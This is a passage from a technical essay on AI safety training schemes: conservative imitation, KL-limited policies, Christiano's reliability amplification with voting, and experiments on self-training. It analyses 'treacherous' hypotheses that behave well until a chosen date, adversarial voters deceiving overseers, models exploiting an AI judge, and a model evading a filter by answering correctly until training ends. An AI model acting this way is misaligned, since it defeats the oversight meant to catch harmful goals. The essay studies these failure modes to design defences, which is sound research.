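t²s / ( log(t²s/(27P)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3P^(1/3))) )³.

This bound goes to zero as P does, but very slowly, and it gets worse as t grows. For the clerk, with two actions, w = ½ and α = 1%, s is 120 million. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100% only for events that the clerk would cause less than once in 10^21,400 runs. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible in a world without restarts, but its numerical bound is useless, and the simulation is better evidence of how the method behaves. The theorem requires a "fair" environment, in which an action has the same effect whoever takes it.

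#### Objections to conservative imitation

The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly, which is rarely true of a person. In the example with account X, this can fail if the clerk mistypes an account number in February. The honest hypothesis gave such an error zero probability, so it is ruled out. If the treacherous hypothesis allows for typing errors, it remains, and with no competing hypothesis left, the agent pays X on 1 March without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that the agent will make a bad event unlikely if the hypothesis closest to the demonstrator does, but they leave this to future work.

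The designer also has to choose α without knowing w, although α should be well below w. If α is too large, the true hypothesis may drop out, and if it is too small, many bad hypotheses stay in and the agent keeps asking.

Running every hypothesis at every step is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time and giving shorter ones more weight, which makes the method computable in principle. But a demonstrator who takes 1,000 bits to describe would start with a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller still, the bound on requests for help would be above 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

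They propose starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice. If half of the hypotheses are wrong about each choice, the weight of the true hypothesis roughly doubles with each demonstration, and a thousand demonstrations could be enough. They also note that this fails when the wrong hypotheses agree with the demonstrator almost everywhere and each one errs at a different step. Treacherous hypotheses are like this by design. Demonstrations in January can't rule out a hypothesis that errs only in March, so each such hypothesis may require a separate request for help later.

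The bound also doesn't determine when the requests will come. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent, all with the same leading hypothesis, which turns bad on 1 March, so that all of them ask for help that morning. At ten minutes each, answering them would take about 1,700 hours, and anyone who wanted the system to stall could plan around that date. Sharing answers would greatly reduce the work, because the first answer rules out the hypothesis for every copy. This only works if the copies can wait a few minutes, which an agent in the middle of a phone call can't always do.

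A practical version would replace the full list of hypotheses with a few separately trained imitators and ask the demonstrator for help when they disagree. The guarantee would then depend on at least one of those imitators being right at every step. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which deferring to the demonstrator when imitators disagreed made the learner more robust.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

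Developers more often use a looser method, training a policy to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from a trusted policy. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the trusted one to produce a given trajectory, averaged over the new policy's own trajectories. Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent's total divergence from the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero.

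A limit on the divergence gives weak protection against rare events. The table shows how likely an event can become if the divergence over the whole trajectory is at most 1.

| Probability under the trusted policy | Highest probability under the new policy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% |

A new policy can reach these figures by acting like the trusted one in most runs and diverging as much as the limit allows in the rest. A penalty that holds the divergence to 0.001 per step still allows a total of 1 over 1,000 steps. A limit on how much more likely the new policy can make any trajectory is much stronger. If that limit is a factor of ten, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the new one.

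The source of the trusted policy also matters. If it is a learned imitation of a person, it may be an average over many hypotheses about that person. If the treacherous hypothesis about account X has a weight of 1%, the averaged imitator pays X with probability 1% on 1 March. A policy that earns reward from that payment could raise the probability to 36% within a divergence limit of 1. Under the minimum rule, the probability starts at zero, and a limit on either the divergence or the ratio keeps it there.

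## Repeating amplification during training

Christiano wanted reliability amplification for a training scheme that runs in cycles. Each cycle starts with capability amplification, in which copies of the current policy work on a task as a group. A new policy then learns to imitate the group's answers at the speed of a single copy, a step called distillation. Copies of the new policy form the group for the next cycle.

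Failure rates compound over cycles just as they do over steps. Suppose a group makes ten decisions and fails if any of them is bad. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, the first group fails 1% of the time, and so does a policy that imitates it perfectly. A second group, made of copies of that policy, fails 9.5% of the time, and a third fails 63% of the time.

### The threshold

A vote in every cycle can reverse this growth. If three groups each fail with probability 10ε and the result is bad only when a majority fail, the failure rate after one cycle is about 3(10ε)², or 300ε². This is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.35%.

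| Starting failure rate | After one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 0.3% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |

Voting on each decision before combining the results is much more reliable, and Christiano's code does this. If three copies vote on each of the ten decisions, the failure rate becomes about 10 × 3ε², or 30ε², with the same thirty calls. The threshold rises to about one in 30, and a policy that starts with a 1% failure rate improves to 0.3% and then to 0.03%.

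Imitation happens after the vote, so the vote can't remove errors introduced during imitation until the next cycle. If three groups vote on results and each round of training adds 0.05% to the failure rate, the rate settles at about 0.06%, provided it starts below 0.27%. If each round adds more than 0.083%, the rate grows from any starting point. Christiano also expected the reliability of the learning procedure and of the person at the start of the process to limit how far the scheme could go.

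The calculation also assumes that the voters in each cycle fail independently. Copies of one trained policy share any bad goal, so a vote among them can't remove it. Training three policies per cycle from different random starting points would help, although all three would still learn from the same answers.

### When the vote only multiplies the error

Christiano regarded an error proportional to ε² as the best case, because it requires two benign voters always to recognise a bad proposal. More likely, one adversarial voter wins with some probability q, and the vote changes ε to about 3εq. Combining ten decisions then gives about 30εq per cycle, whichever operation comes first. The cycle reduces ε only if q is below about 1/30, whatever the starting value of ε.

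In the model of the three-agent vote, q stays below 1/30 only if a benign voter approves a bad proposal less than 4.9% of the time. Even o1's 6% approval rate on ordinary bad answers would make the failure rate grow by about a quarter per cycle. If the committee abstains on ties, q is the square of the approval rate, so that rate can be as high as 18%. Abstaining also does less harm during training than in use, since the system can drop the question and train on another one.

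A system can also vote several times per cycle. At q = 7%, one vote multiplies the error by 0.21, and two votes multiply it by 0.044, which more than offsets a tenfold increase in error.

### Trading capability for reliability

More votes cost capability, because the voters spend time on proposals that they could have spent on the task. Christiano therefore asked when the two kinds of amplification together produce a net gain in both. Let one round of reliability amplification divide the failure rate by R and lower capability by Δ, and let one round of capability amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and raise capability by Δ′. Christiano's condition is

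Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The capability gained per unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. With m rounds of capability amplification and n votes, capability rises if mΔ′ > nΔ, and reliability rises if n log R > m log R′. Some m and n satisfy both inequalities exactly when the condition holds.

With ten decisions per group and q = 7%, R′ is 10 and R is 4.8, so the system needs about 1.5 votes for every round of capability amplification. Each vote can reduce capability by up to about two thirds of what one round adds before the votes cancel the gain. With q = 26%, the figure for voters who approve a third of bad proposals, the system needs more than nine votes per round, and each can remove only about a tenth of the gain. Nesting nine votes would also take nearly 20,000 copies per decision, unless the system trained a new policy between votes.

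Christiano argued that if voting squares the error, the scheme is almost guaranteed to work once the failure rate ε is small enough. A fixed number of capability rounds makes up for the capability lost in a vote, and those rounds raise the failure rate only by a constant factor. But ε may have to be very small. If making up for one vote on the results takes three capability rounds, and each raises the failure rate tenfold, the rate just before the vote is 1,000ε. The starting rate then has to be below one in three million for the vote to leave it lower than it started.

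Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain. It treats R and Δ as constants, but a more capable policy would be better at deceiving its fellow voters, which would lower R in later cycles.

### Does reinforcement learning amplify reliability by itself?

So far the new policy has learned by imitation. It could instead learn by reinforcement, with an overseer rating its actions. Christiano argued that this method already provides some reliability amplification. Suppose the overseer rates a good action 0.9 and a harmful one 0, but 1% of the time an adversarial overseer swaps the ratings. The average rating is 0.891 for the good action and 0.009 for the harmful one. An imitator of this overseer would choose the harmful action 1% of the time, while an agent that maximises the average rating would never choose it.

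Christiano cautioned that real training isn't exact. An agent that maximises its rating imperfectly still makes some bad decisions, and capability amplification could multiply them until explicit voting became necessary.

The argument is also weaker for discretionary choices. An overseer who is adversarial 1% of the time can reverse the agent's preference between two actions only if their honest ratings differ by less than about 0.01, but this includes the choice between equally good suppliers. If the overseer rates both X and Y at 1 when honest, and rates X at 1 and Y at 0 when adversarial, the average ratings are 1 and 0.99. An agent that maximises the average then sends all 400 orders to X, compared with 300 when one voter out of three was adversarial.

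#### Experiments with unreliable ratings

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the ordinary-error part of the argument. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 programming problems with three automatic tests each. The training method compares a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed every test result for the whole group.

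With correct ratings, the trained model scored 0.890 on 90 new problems. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, lost about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so reversing a fraction p of groups multiplies the average push by 1−2p. The model held up at p = 20% because the push was weaker but still in the right direction. The uncertainty is larger than the measured losses, though, since the 95% interval with 20% reversed runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

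These scores are averages, whereas Christiano's argument is about rare and very bad actions. The model scored only 0.89 even with perfect ratings, which fits the caveat about inexact training. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who found that noise does hurt this kind of training.

Plesner and colleagues point out that random reversals also leave out shared blind spots. If an overseer always overrates a particular kind of bad answer, its average rating is wrong too, and training makes that kind of answer more common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that ratings from AI models can contain systematic bias as well as random noise.

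When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that judged the programs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The smaller judge's ratings kept rising while the trained model's true performance fell, which is consistent with the model having learned to exploit the judge. Each judge had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

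Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* draws a practical conclusion about filters that catch cheating. Reinforcement learning optimises against a filter's mistakes, so the filter has to be more reliable than one that only selects examples for a new model to imitate. That limits how much of the voting a developer can leave to reinforcement learning. It may matter more as the trained model overtakes its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates that a chain in which each model oversees a stronger one succeeds less than 52% of the time when the last model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. (In chess, a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points out of eleven.)

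### Christiano's code and the first experiments

Christiano published a program, ALBA, that sets out the whole training scheme. In the README, Christiano calls the system theoretical and says it has "deal-breaking problems". The program uses stand-ins for powerful learning methods, one of which memorises what an agent does and asks the agent again whenever something new comes up. Adding the three-agent approval vote moved one item in the code from a list of things that will fail to a list of things that need improvement. The code makes the proposal precise but provides no evidence about failure rates.

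*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first real training runs. A teacher broke each question into smaller ones, the learner answered those, and the teacher combined the answers into a new training example. In one task, the learner had to apply the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. The teacher could get the result of 32 shuffles by asking the learner for 16 and then 16 more.

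The learner mastered this and four other toy tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. A program broke the questions down, so the experiments don't show whether people could do the same for real work.

The learner was always less accurate than the teacher it was copying. The teacher was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the learner was at the level below, because it needed several right answers from the learner. If every level of imitation added an independent 0.1% error, the errors would reach 3.1% at 32 shuffles, five levels up. The experiments did not use a committee vote to counter these errors. However, the teacher consulted an average of the learner's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable, and in the path-finding task it compared two candidate answers and kept the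 better one.

#### Möhn's study of overseer failures

Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to test whether the cycle needs explicit voting. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to adapt the 2018 system to reinforcement learning, deliberately make the overseer fail, and measure how the overall failure rate changes. Möhn's code, *amplification*, adds such failures to the original system and runs a tiny model on the shuffling task.

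The one encouraging result in the only experiment report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, was that the learner became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. Möhn wrote that the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes. Möhn left alignment research in 2020, and the reinforcement-learning experiments remained unfinished.

The result doesn't contradict the 2018 finding, because the two teachers failed for different reasons. A learner that fits thousands of examples can average out scattered errors, but not errors that follow a pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows the difference in a small model trained on data in which half the answers were wrong. When the wrong answers followed ten different rules, the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time. When they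 all followed one rule, the figure was 47%, no better than chance. Plurality voting has the same weakness when all the errors agree.

Even with ten rules, the model put only about 39% of its probability on the right answers. A learner that samples its answers would still make many mistakes, and most of the gain comes from always giving the most likely answer.

### Later work on models that learn from their own answers

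Since then, researchers have trained models repeatedly on their own output, which is the closest available test of the cycle. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) introduced the term "error avalanching" for a failure in which each version learns the previous version's mistakes and adds to them, until performance collapses within a few rounds. Checking the model's answers against each other slowed this in an addition task, but accumulated errors eventually ended the training.

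The most detailed results come from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained small models on problems with known answers, then repeatedly had them answer slightly harder problems and learn from those answers. On multiplication, training began with numbers of up to five digits. After seven rounds without a filter, the models got only 13.7% of six-digit problems right.

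The remedy was to start five models from different random seeds and keep an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, a single model was right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With a second filter that removed suspiciously short answers, the models reached near-perfect accuracy on nine-digit multiplication by round 31.

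The majority vote worked at 31% accuracy because wrong products scatter over many numbers and the system could discard a problem when the models disagreed. A vote that always had to answer could have done badly. Discarding can use up a lot of problems. If the five models were independent and equally accurate on every problem, four or more would agree on the right answer only 3.5% of the time. The problems that are kept also tend to be easier, so the method depends on raising the difficulty slowly.

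The same thing happened with path-finding in mazes. Training started with paths of up to nine moves, and without a filter the quality of the data fell until learning collapsed. When the system kept only answers on which three models agreed, the models learned to solve paths of 30 moves. Models adding numbers written with the last digit first went from 16 digits to 100 without a filter. Whether the cycle needs a vote therefore depends on how many errors each round adds.

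A single round of combining and imitating can also reduce differences between training runs. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) trained seven pools of 24 models to work out the grammar of sentences without labelled examples. Single models scored from 0.01 to 1.00, depending largely on the random seed. Models trained on each pool's combined output scored between 0.839 and 0.994. Some single models did better, but identifying them requires the right answers.

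None of these experiments included an adversarial model. Such a model could defeat the multiplication filter by answering every training problem correctly and waiting until later to act on its harmful goal. Lee and colleagues continued training the same models from one round to the next, so such a goal might persist through all 31 rounds. Training new models from scratch on the filtered answers would give each cycle a new set of voters, but would require repeating the early training every time.
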